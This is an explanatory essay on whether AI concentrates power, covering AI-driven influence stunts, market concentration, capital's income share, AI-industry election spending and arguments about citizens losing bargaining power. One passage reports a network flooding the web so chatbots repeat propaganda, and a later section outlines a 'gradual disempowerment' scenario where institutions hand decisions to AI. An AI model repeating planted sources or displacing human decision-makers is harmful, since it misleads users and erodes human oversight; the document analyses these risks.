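The clearest cases of individuals using AI for influence are mostly stunts or tests. In January 2024, Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, arranged phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Biden won the primary. Kramer said afterwards that he had acted alone to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and that $500 had bought him about $5 million worth of attention. Within three weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law already barred unsolicited automated calls with AI-generated voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. If Kramer's account of his motives is true, he got the attention he wanted, but it came from journalists and regulators reacting to the fake, and the next person to try the same trick would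 get much less.

Public consultations look like an easier target, because officials must accept comments from anyone. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's healthcare. More than half of all the comments on the proposal were his. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) that people could not tell them from real ones. He then told the agency about the fake comments, so the experiment could not show whether they would have changed the decision.

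A case from 2017 suggests that flooding a regulator with comments might not change its decision. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that a single college student had sent the Federal Communications Commission more than 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping its net neutrality rules, using invented names and no generative AI. The commission repealed the rules anyway. A language model would have made the comments more varied and harder to filter out, but the commissioners could have ignored them just as easily.

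Candidates have not had much success either. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton in 2024 as "AI Steve", promising to take his policies from voters' conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot gave him publicity around the world, but he received only 179 votes. Many other candidates presumably use AI to draft speeches and leaflets without mentioning it.

AI did much more for someone who already had a following. In December 2023 Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison. His party used a clone of his voice to deliver a speech from notes he had passed to his lawyers, and millions of people watched. In the election two months later, candidates backed by the party won more seats than any other group. Khan's popularity explains most of that result, and AI only helped him reach voters from prison. His opponents formed the government, and Khan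 stayed in prison.

Synthetic personalities can build a following from nothing, at least in entertainment. Aitana López, a computer-generated model, had gained more than 100,000 Instagram followers by the end of 2023. However, a Spanish agency, rather than an individual, created and runs the account, and uses it to sell advertising rather than to promote opinions.

These cases cannot show how often individuals succeed, because reporters and investigators notice stunts, frauds and famous names. A tenant who uses a chatbot to organise the neighbours and get a rent rise reversed has gained some influence, but probably nobody outside the building will hear about it. Quiet uses like this may well outnumber the publicised ones, and they fit what people mostly ask chatbots for, which is advice, information and help with writing.

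### When rivals use AI too

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, people heard from only one side, whereas in a real contest an opponent usually responds. If two campaigners reach the same voters with equally persuasive chatbots, their efforts largely cancel, as in the contest formula. But a campaigner who can get three times as many people to listen keeps that advantage in reach however good both chatbots become.

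AI's effect on opinion also fades, which makes this worse for people with fewer resources. When most of a shift in opinion disappears within months, the side that can afford to keep repeating its message has the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that large companies, parties and governments might gain most, because they could replace their paid canvassers with something better and cheaper. They also suggest that smaller groups could benefit instead. A small charity that could never afford professional fundraisers could now have the equivalent of very good ones. This seems most plausible where the charity already has a list of supporters who will read its messages, since it then lacks only skill and staff.

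Adopting AI early can also help, as it briefly did for bidders on Freelancer.com. A campaigner whose opponents have not yet adopted AI may have a similar temporary advantage, which could last through one election but not a whole political career.

### Attention, trust and office

For anyone who wants to influence many strangers, attention and trust now seem harder to get than good content. In 2024, LAist reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, thought AI did not solve the main problem for covert campaigns, which was distribution. The campaigns of 2026 support this, since they got furthest where they could use an institution's readers or authority. People can buy attention, as AI companies and their owners do when they spend on politics, but they can't buy trust as reliably.

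Public office matters differently because it includes the right to make decisions. The commissioners who repealed the net neutrality rules did not need to refute millions of public comments, and Khan's voters could not make him prime minister. AI can help a person win office or address officeholders, but it does not give that person the votes that decide the outcome.

Content still matters where somebody is obliged to read it. A planning committee has to consider an objection, a court has to consider a claim, and a landlord takes some risk by ignoring a competent legal letter. In these cases, an individual with a chatbot can gain real influence over a decision that affects them. The gain may shrink as more people do the same, because officials can ration their attention, as arXiv does.

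These limits could loosen if people begin to trust AI agents that they have known for a long time. The conversations in the experiments were between strangers and lasted minutes, whereas an agent could remember a person's worries and keep in touch for a year. Someone who ran many such agents would not need existing friends or readers to gain influence, though platforms are likely to tighten their checks on whether users are real people. Audiences could instead grow wary of arguments that they know come from AI, but so far, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

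The other development, already under way, is that ChatGPT and its competitors are getting the attention that a campaigner's own chatbot cannot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci describes how a Russian network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 in the hope that chatbots would repeat them, and says that politicians have begun to shape what chatbots say about them. An individual could try this too, and one well-placed web page might reach more people than a thousand messages. But chatbot companies choose which sources their chatbots rely on and which positions they will argue for. The companies could quickly exclude such a page, and they can influence the same audience without having to find it first.

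## Whether the gains collect in a few firms and owners

A handful of companies run the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, and a fairly small number of founders and investors own much of those companies. Gains from AI can collect in a few hands in two ways. A few suppliers could take most of the money that customers spend on AI. Or the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and other productive assets) could take a growing share of all income, leaving a smaller share for people who live by wages.

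Concentration among AI suppliers and harm to wage earners could each happen without the other. Fifty competing companies might sell AI labour so cheaply that employers stopped hiring, which would hurt wage earners without making any supplier rich. Or a single company might own all the best models, and wages could still rise if those models weren't much use without people working alongside them.

### Why AI may have few suppliers

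A frontier model costs a great deal to develop, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose development costs $2 billion a year and each customer costs another $50 a year to serve. A company with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $250 a year to break even, while a company with 100 million has to charge only $70. If the larger company charges $100, it makes a good profit, and the smaller one can't match that price without losing money.

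Having many users may also improve the product. The developer learns from their conversations where its model fails, and can often use those conversations to train the next one. Scarce chips also make it harder to enter the market, because a newcomer has to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

High fixed costs do not guarantee high profits, though. If two companies have each spent their $2 billion on equally good models, each gains by winning a customer at any price above $50, and they may push the price down almost that far. Customers do very well, but neither company recovers its development costs, and one may eventually give up or sell itself to the other. Low prices today are therefore weak evidence that many suppliers will exist in ten years.

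### How concentrated the supply chain is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares of a market:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two largest merge, it rises to 5,400. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies with the same score, so the original four are about as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones. American agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

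In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) calculated or collected this index for each layer of the AI supply chain, using figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
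| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and packaging joins the two. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations, but Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of them. That share alone would add almost 7,400 to the index. Further upstream, a country matters more than any company, because China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Public debate is mostly about the companies that make models, which are the least concentrated part of the chain by this measure.

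The score for models is also the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service programmers use to access many companies' models, so it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Chinese developers accounted for about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in July, which is unlikely to match their share of global spending on AI. A market where one chatbot had half the users would score at least 2,500, more than twice Akimitsu's figure. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whose work Akimitsu cites, expect economies of scale in compute, data and talent to make this layer more concentrated.

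A dominant supplier can do more harm by raising its price when its product makes up a large part of the buyer's costs. If an input accounts for a tenth of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by 10 per cent. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so Akimitsu thinks the danger is that China will stop selling it, as it did to the United States in 2024, rather than raise its price. Accelerators are a large part of the cost of AI computing, so their price matters a great deal. Competition among model makers does little to limit what a dominant chipmaker can charge. If ten evenly matched laboratories all bid for one firm's chips, much of the profit from AI may go to the chipmaker.

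### How much of the value suppliers keep

Evenly matched rivals and cheaper open-weight models limit what model developers can charge. A developer that raised its price sharply would soon lose customers who did not need the best model.

History also suggests that the inventors of a technology keep little of its value. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, not to the railways' owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century captured about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

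Even a small share of the value AI creates could be an enormous sum. When Amodei warned of personal fortunes in the trillions, he imagined AI, chip and application companies with revenues of about $3 trillion a year and valuations of about $30 trillion. The world's labour costs about $60 trillion a year. A company could reach $3 trillion in revenue by doing a quarter of that work ($15 trillion's worth) at a fifth of what people charge. Its customers would save the other $12 trillion. Competition might force them to pass most of that on in lower prices, or their shareholders might keep it. Either way, the people who used to do the work would lose $15 trillion a year in pay unless they found other paid work.

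Anthropic has told investors that its market is worth $30 trillion a year, roughly the GDP of the United States, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). That figure, ten times Amodei's $3 trillion, is what a company would earn if it took the entire market, not a forecast of sales.

### How income divides between capital and labour

A standard model of how output depends on capital and labour is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

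*Y* = (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The number *a* sets how much weight capital has, and *r* sets how easily capital and labour can replace each other. If capital earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, its owners receive this share of all income:

capital share = *aK*^*r* / (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), describes how strongly firms react to prices. In an example from the economist Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment for each worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, it is about 0.5.

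Suppose *a* is 0.4 and capital per worker grows from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 1/2. The square root of 100 is 10, so the capital share becomes 4/(4 + 0.6), or 87 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the share becomes 0.004/(0.004 + 0.6), which is less than 1 per cent.

| Capital per worker | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 1 | Capital share, elasticity 2 |
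|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low, there are soon too few workers to use additional capital. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so extra hammers become cheap and carpenters become the scarce resource. When the elasticity is high, new machines can do the carpenter's work too, and their owners keep earning from each additional one.

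Between the first row and the last, wages grow by a factor of about 2.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 2. In the second case, however, the total income of capital's owners grows by a factor of 46, so wage earners fall far behind despite a large absolute gain. The model only adds capital to a fixed technology. AI that takes over people's tasks changes the technology itself, and that can make wages fall.

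The forecast therefore depends mainly on how fully AI replaces people. Suppose that AI reads a hospital's scans, writes its notes and plans its treatments, but patients insist on human nurses. As everything else gets cheaper, nurses take up more of the hospital's budget, and labour's share may even rise. If patients come to accept robot nurses, their demand for human ones no longer protects labour's share. Machines can have this effect without being identical to people, as long as they are close enough that customers don't shift their spending to whatever humans still make.

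### Trammell and Patel's forecast

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started the main recent dispute about whether the gains will concentrate with *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025. The title comes from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn better returns, inequality tends to keep growing until a war or some other shock interrupts it.

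Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. If capital could easily have replaced labour, its share of income should have risen as societies accumulated more of it, but in rich countries that share stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital was not a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. When the rich accumulated more capital, they drove down its return and pushed up wages, so this source of inequality corrected itself.

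Trammell and Patel consider full automation, in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute for it. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100 per cent, and people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Poorer families' wealth is mostly or partly in their homes, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. If everyone saved equally and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

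They expect it to rise further because returns are unequal. The fastest growth often happens in young companies whose shares the public cannot buy, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If two fortunes start equal and one grows by 8 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent, the first will be about four times as large after 50 years. At present a founder with no money can still overtake an heir, but this would end once AI systems founded the companies and heirs owned those systems. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment and employ their many underemployed workers.

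The public used to share in much more of a company's growth. For example, Google was worth $23 billion when it listed in 2004, and public shareholders received nearly all of its later growth, to about $4 trillion, according to Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*. That is a 170-fold increase. Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $350 billion in January 2026, and growing by the same multiple would make it worth about $60 trillion.

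### Replies from economists and other critics

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but argues that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from a rising share to one that approaches 100 per cent. A share that high would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on each additional machine always covers its loss of value plus what savers require to put off spending.

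Fast progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, a rate that Trammell and Patel also cite for AI chips. If savers want a 3 per cent return after that loss, the machines have to earn 33 per cent a year.

The earlier example shows how much depends on this threshold. With an elasticity of 2, the return on an extra unit of capital is 0.16 + 0.24/√(*K*/*L*). It falls from 40 per cent towards 16 per cent as capital accumulates. Savers stop adding capital when the return no longer covers what they need.

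| Return needed each year | Capital per worker when growth stops | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 48% |
| 20% | 36 | 80% |
| 13% | Never stops | Approaches 100% |

These figures illustrate the logic and are not a forecast. In the same economy, capital can end up with half of all income or nearly all of it, depending on how quickly machines lose value. Trammell and Patel could answer that AI will also make machines more productive. If better technology doubled the output of any combination of machines and workers, the lowest possible return would double to 32 per cent, and growth in the second row would no longer stop.

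Albrecht's objection is stronger against their endpoint than against the general worry. Even a rise in capital's share of income to 70 or 80 per cent would be a huge change, and it would greatly increase inequality because so few people own most company shares. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether a global tax on capital would help, since Albrecht expects much of its cost to fall on wages.

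The technology analyst Ben Thompson objects to the scenario's political assumptions in *AI and the Human Condition*. Thompson doubts that today's property law would survive to protect AI's owners if AI could do everything, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Thompson also expects people to invent new work that others value, as they did when farming stopped employing most of the population. The first objection is not very reassuring, because whoever overturned property law might take even more than the shareholders had. The second assumes that people will prefer some things because a human made them, as does the hospital example.

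### Whether AI favours pooled capital

Trammell and Patel's argument is about replacing workers, while *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes an argument about information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero. People who produce it have earned money only because something got in the way of copying, such as patents, secrecy, or the difficulty of working out what a large amount of information implied.

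AI removes much of that difficulty. Suppose a small laboratory publishes measurements of a thousand new materials, one of which would make a better battery. Finding it used to take specialists months, and the laboratory had the best specialists and a head start. Now any company with enough compute can find it in an afternoon, and the one that already owns a battery factory profits most. A large company can also keep its own measurements private and use them in its own products, so it still has a reason to pay for research when the small laboratory no longer does.

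Vincent and colleagues add that two organisations' information is usually worth more combined than separate, which gives organisations a reason to merge. They see no natural limit to this. At the extreme, they imagine a "capital singularity", where very few actors, or only one, hold most of the money, information and market power. As a remedy, they propose that journalists, researchers and other producers bargain collectively with AI companies.

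Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much more the combined information is worth. Large organisations also have well-known problems, including slow decisions and managers who don't know what their staff are doing, although AI may reduce these too. If easy copying hurts everyone who produces information, it also hurts the leading AI laboratories, because rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. The laboratories could avoid this by keeping their best models to themselves.

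### Income and fortunes so far

Workers' share of income in American businesses outside farming was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). It was about 65 per cent in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026) and still 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

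Most of the decline in the labour share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The official index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a share of about 56.5 per cent in 2017, so roughly two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened by then. The share then fell by almost a percentage point in the year to September 2026, about twice the average pace since 2000. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but one year is a short period and the government often revises these figures. Over that year, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation while productivity rose by 2.1 per cent, so workers gained slightly in absolute terms but fell behind relative to owners.

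By a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they make up less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Corporate profits reached 12.1 per cent in the first quarter, the highest share since 1950, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by WSWS (2026).

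A falling labour share can have causes other than machines replacing people. Akimitsu cites Simcha Barkai's finding that the shares of labour and of ordinary returns on capital fell together while pure profits rose. This suggests that firms were gaining the power to charge more, in which case concentration among suppliers was itself reducing workers' share. But economists dispute how much concentration has increased. Akimitsu also cites a study in which the median HHI, a measure of concentration, fell in narrowly defined American product markets between 1994 and 2019.

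Personal fortunes have grown much faster than pay. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in March 2026, about 400 more than a year earlier, with a combined $20.1 trillion (The Straits Times, *Elon Musk worth $1 trillion in new Forbes list*, 2026). By 1 December, the ten richest people together had $2.8 trillion (Nairametrics, *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026*, 2026). Eight of the ten made their money in technology, though mostly from companies that were already huge before ChatGPT.

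Elon Musk, the richest AI leader, had $890 billion, or about 3 per cent of American GDP. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* estimates that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller had about 1.5 per cent at his peak. Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion in June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX listed its shares, so Amodei's forecast of trillion-dollar fortunes has already come true once. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI, but Musk's wealth also depends on rockets, satellites and cars.

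Whether AI companies produce more such fortunes depends on how much of each company its founders own. Anthropic's seven co-founders each had about $3.7 billion in January 2026, according to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). That estimate appears to rest on a company valuation of $183 billion, which would make each stake about 2 per cent. At a valuation of $30 trillion, the same stake would be worth $600 billion, though the founders have promised to give most of it away. Musk, by comparison, owns an estimated 38 per cent of SpaceX.

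Fortunes on this scale are also unstable. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Musk's fell from $1.32 trillion in mid-June to $684 billion at the start of August, then rose to $1.04 trillion in October. Jensen Huang of Nvidia lost $44 billion in November and dropped out of the top ten. David Kirsch of the University of Maryland told AFP that estimates of Musk's wealth were "highly speculative" because they depend on growth that may never come. By Musk's own account, cash makes up under a thousandth of his fortune. But shares usually carry votes, which an owner keeps when the price falls. Musk said in 2025 that he wanted a large enough stake in Tesla to have a "strong influence" over it while it built a "robot army".

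## How economic advantage becomes political power

The wealth of AI company owners could become political power if they used it to influence officeholders, or if AI left ordinary people with much less to bargain with. Wealth alone gives the owners no right to pass laws or command police. The 2026 American elections provide some evidence of how well money buys influence. The loss of bargaining power is still a forecast, based mainly on history.

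### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

In the United States, political groups called super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. In 2026, AI companies, executives and investors provided much of the funding for two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single set of national rules. It had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter rules. Its fund, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

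NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the November vote, gives each network's spending and results. Public First's total comes from the group itself.

| Network | Spending on the midterms | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

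Leading the Future spent about $34 million and groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $39 million, according to a CNBC count of official filings up to 20 October, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. About $58 million of this went on primaries, in which a party chooses its candidate. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future thought its money worked better in primaries, because advertising can make an unfamiliar candidate's name known.

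Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them stood in safe seats and would probably have won without help. The advertisements also seldom mentioned AI, so the victories don't show that voters wanted lighter regulation. One advertisement praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

The two networks clashed most directly in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had been the lead sponsor of New York's AI transparency law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. More than $13 million of the money spent for him came from a committee in the Public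 First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39.

If only money mattered, Bores would have had a 70 per cent chance under the contest formula (19/27). But Lasher also had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, which would lower Bores's chance to 51 per cent (19/37). The district's long-serving congressman and the state's governor supported Lasher too. The prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance at 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks brought Bores national press coverage, so they may have helped him as well as hurt him.

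It is also unclear what Leading the Future gained. Lasher had co-sponsored the AI safety bill the industry opposed, as Gautam Mukunda notes in a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian. In his victory speech, Lasher told the big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

In two other cases, political spending failed more clearly. Leading the Future spent over $4.1 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost even though the state is heavily Republican. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. In a Montana Republican primary, however, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points to a candidate backed by $877,000 in advertisements from a super PAC that Brockman supports. Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots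 candidate could not compete with that kind of money, though advertising alone probably doesn't explain such a large margin.

Election results are a poor measure of how much the AI industry's spending frightens politicians. Mukunda argues that the industry need not win every race, because every American politician now knows it will spend millions against someone it dislikes. The model for this strategy is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent more than $40 million against the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. If a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid the same treatment, election results won't show that influence. But politicians fear voters too. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that this would frighten members of Congress more than the industry's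 spending.

These sums are small compared with the largest fortunes. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as both AI networks together. That is about 0.05 per cent of $890 billion, equivalent to $50 for someone with $100,000. The networks' totals also exclude state contests, for which Meta alone announced $65 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The 2026 results show that money can't reliably determine who wins, but AI's richest owners could spend far more than they have.

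### How market power can buy the rules that protect it

Companies with few competitors have the most reason to spend money on politics. Suppose that a rule keeping newcomers out of a market is worth $1 billion to the companies already in it, and that a $100 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign would be worth $200 million on average. A monopolist would receive all of that, so it could expect to profit from the campaign. If ten equal companies shared the market, one that paid for the campaign alone would receive only $20 million for its $100 million, so each would rather leave it to the others. The rule might cost 100 million customers $10 each, which is too little for most of them to campaign against it.

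Once the rule passes, the monopolist has safer profits and can spend some of them on the next campaign. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales called this loop the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect the same of companies that profit from replacing people with AI. As these companies grow, they gain more influence over policy and public opinion, which helps them grow further.

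The British East India Company is an extreme example of economic advantage becoming political power. In the 1770s, according to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took payments from it. The company collected taxes in India, ran courts, and had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's own. Britain took away the company's territory and army only after the Indian uprising of 1857.

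AI's investors and executives are already asking for favourable rules. Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators who side with the industry could block a strict federal law, but the White House plan would also need 60 votes. The industry can therefore block new federal rules much more easily than it can remove existing state rules.

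The loop also works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing. In 2026, Anthropic often spent money against the political aims of OpenAI's president and investors. A single dominant company would not face that kind of opposition from a rival, so concentration among AI suppliers would affect politics even if it did not affect prices.

### The argument from lost bargaining power

Buying influence assumes that officeholders still have to please voters, since that is why they want campaign money. A more radical argument is that AI could make voters themselves matter less. It has four steps:

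1. Rulers have needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. That need has given ordinary people bargaining power.
3. AI could remove the need.
4. People's formal rights could then outlast the bargaining power behind them.

Few dispute that rulers have depended on other people. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, wrote in September 2026 that political power has always depended on the support of soldiers, police and officials, and on taxpayers' willingness to pay. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

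Being needed seems to bring power only to people who can also withhold their work, organise or go elsewhere. Medieval lords needed their serfs but gave them few rights. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) similarly argues that technology firms offer free meals and laundry because their programmers could otherwise leave for a competitor.

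OpenAI's employees can do all three. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after the New York primary, amid protests from staff. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so their anger could have done the company serious harm. If AI agents did their work, Brockman would have had less reason to listen to them.

The new part of the argument is that AI could replace people in all of these roles. Ball expects that governments may soon be able to use force without cooperative soldiers or police, raise revenue from data centres instead of wages, and automate much of their administration. Kulveit and colleagues add that better surveillance could let a government detect and stop protests before they grow large enough to threaten it.

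The more of its revenue a government gets from taxes on companies, the less it loses when people stop working in protest. These taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. If the rest depended on people's work and spending, and a tenth of the population stopped working, the government would lose about 9 per cent of its revenue. If companies supplied 75 per cent, it would lose only 2.5 per cent. Drago and Laine suggest watching companies' share of revenue as a sign of whether governments still depend on their people. By that measure, rich countries still depend on them heavily.

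People could lose their bargaining power even if elections continue. Ball writes that people can be on their way to disempowerment even if they still vote for their representatives. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

They also argue that redistribution could weaken citizens politically. If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but people would then rely on the government for food and rent. They would also have less power to make it keep paying, because it would no longer depend on them for revenue.

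### Who would end up with the power

Ball, Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that most people could lose their leverage, but they differ on who would gain it.

| Account | Who ends up with power | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Any state, company or small group that nobody can counterbalance | Keeping power no longer requires a bargain with the rest of society |
| Drago and Laine | Several rival states and AI companies, with the owners of land, energy and chips | They earn more by investing in AI than in people |
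| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human being | Competition pushes every institution to hand more decisions to AI |

Ball wants a balance of power rather than the greatest possible decentralisation, because a world in which any individual could easily harm millions would also be unbalanced. Drago and Laine expect AI to arrive gradually enough that no single state or company gets a decisive lead, so they worry more about oligarchy than dictatorship.

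In the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, elites may lose power along with everyone else. A chief executive who overrules the company's AI systems loses business to competitors who don't, and a minister may no longer understand the rules their ministry applies. This would be a different disaster from AI's owners ruling everyone else. Evidence that institutions are handing decisions to AI therefore does not show that power is concentrating in a few people's hands.

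### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that hundreds of books and articles argue that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, badly run and prone to civil war. Drago and Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse, in which powerful organisations lose their reason to invest in people once they get their revenue from AI.

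The comparison with oil states is less gloomy than the name suggests, because countries with similar oil wealth have treated their people differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's figure fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's government had reason to fear a revolt, so it provided public services to win support.

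Oman's case fits the bargaining argument well. Omanis had leverage because they could endanger the regime, even though the state did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive AI, since a government with good surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

Norway is the most hopeful case. When it found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a lively press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. The United States, where most of the richest AI companies are based, also had elections and courts long before AI.

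Norway's success was not automatic, though, even with good institutions. Developments in the early years of its oil industry seemed in some ways to be heading toward corruption under powerful figures from the security sector, according to NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources*.

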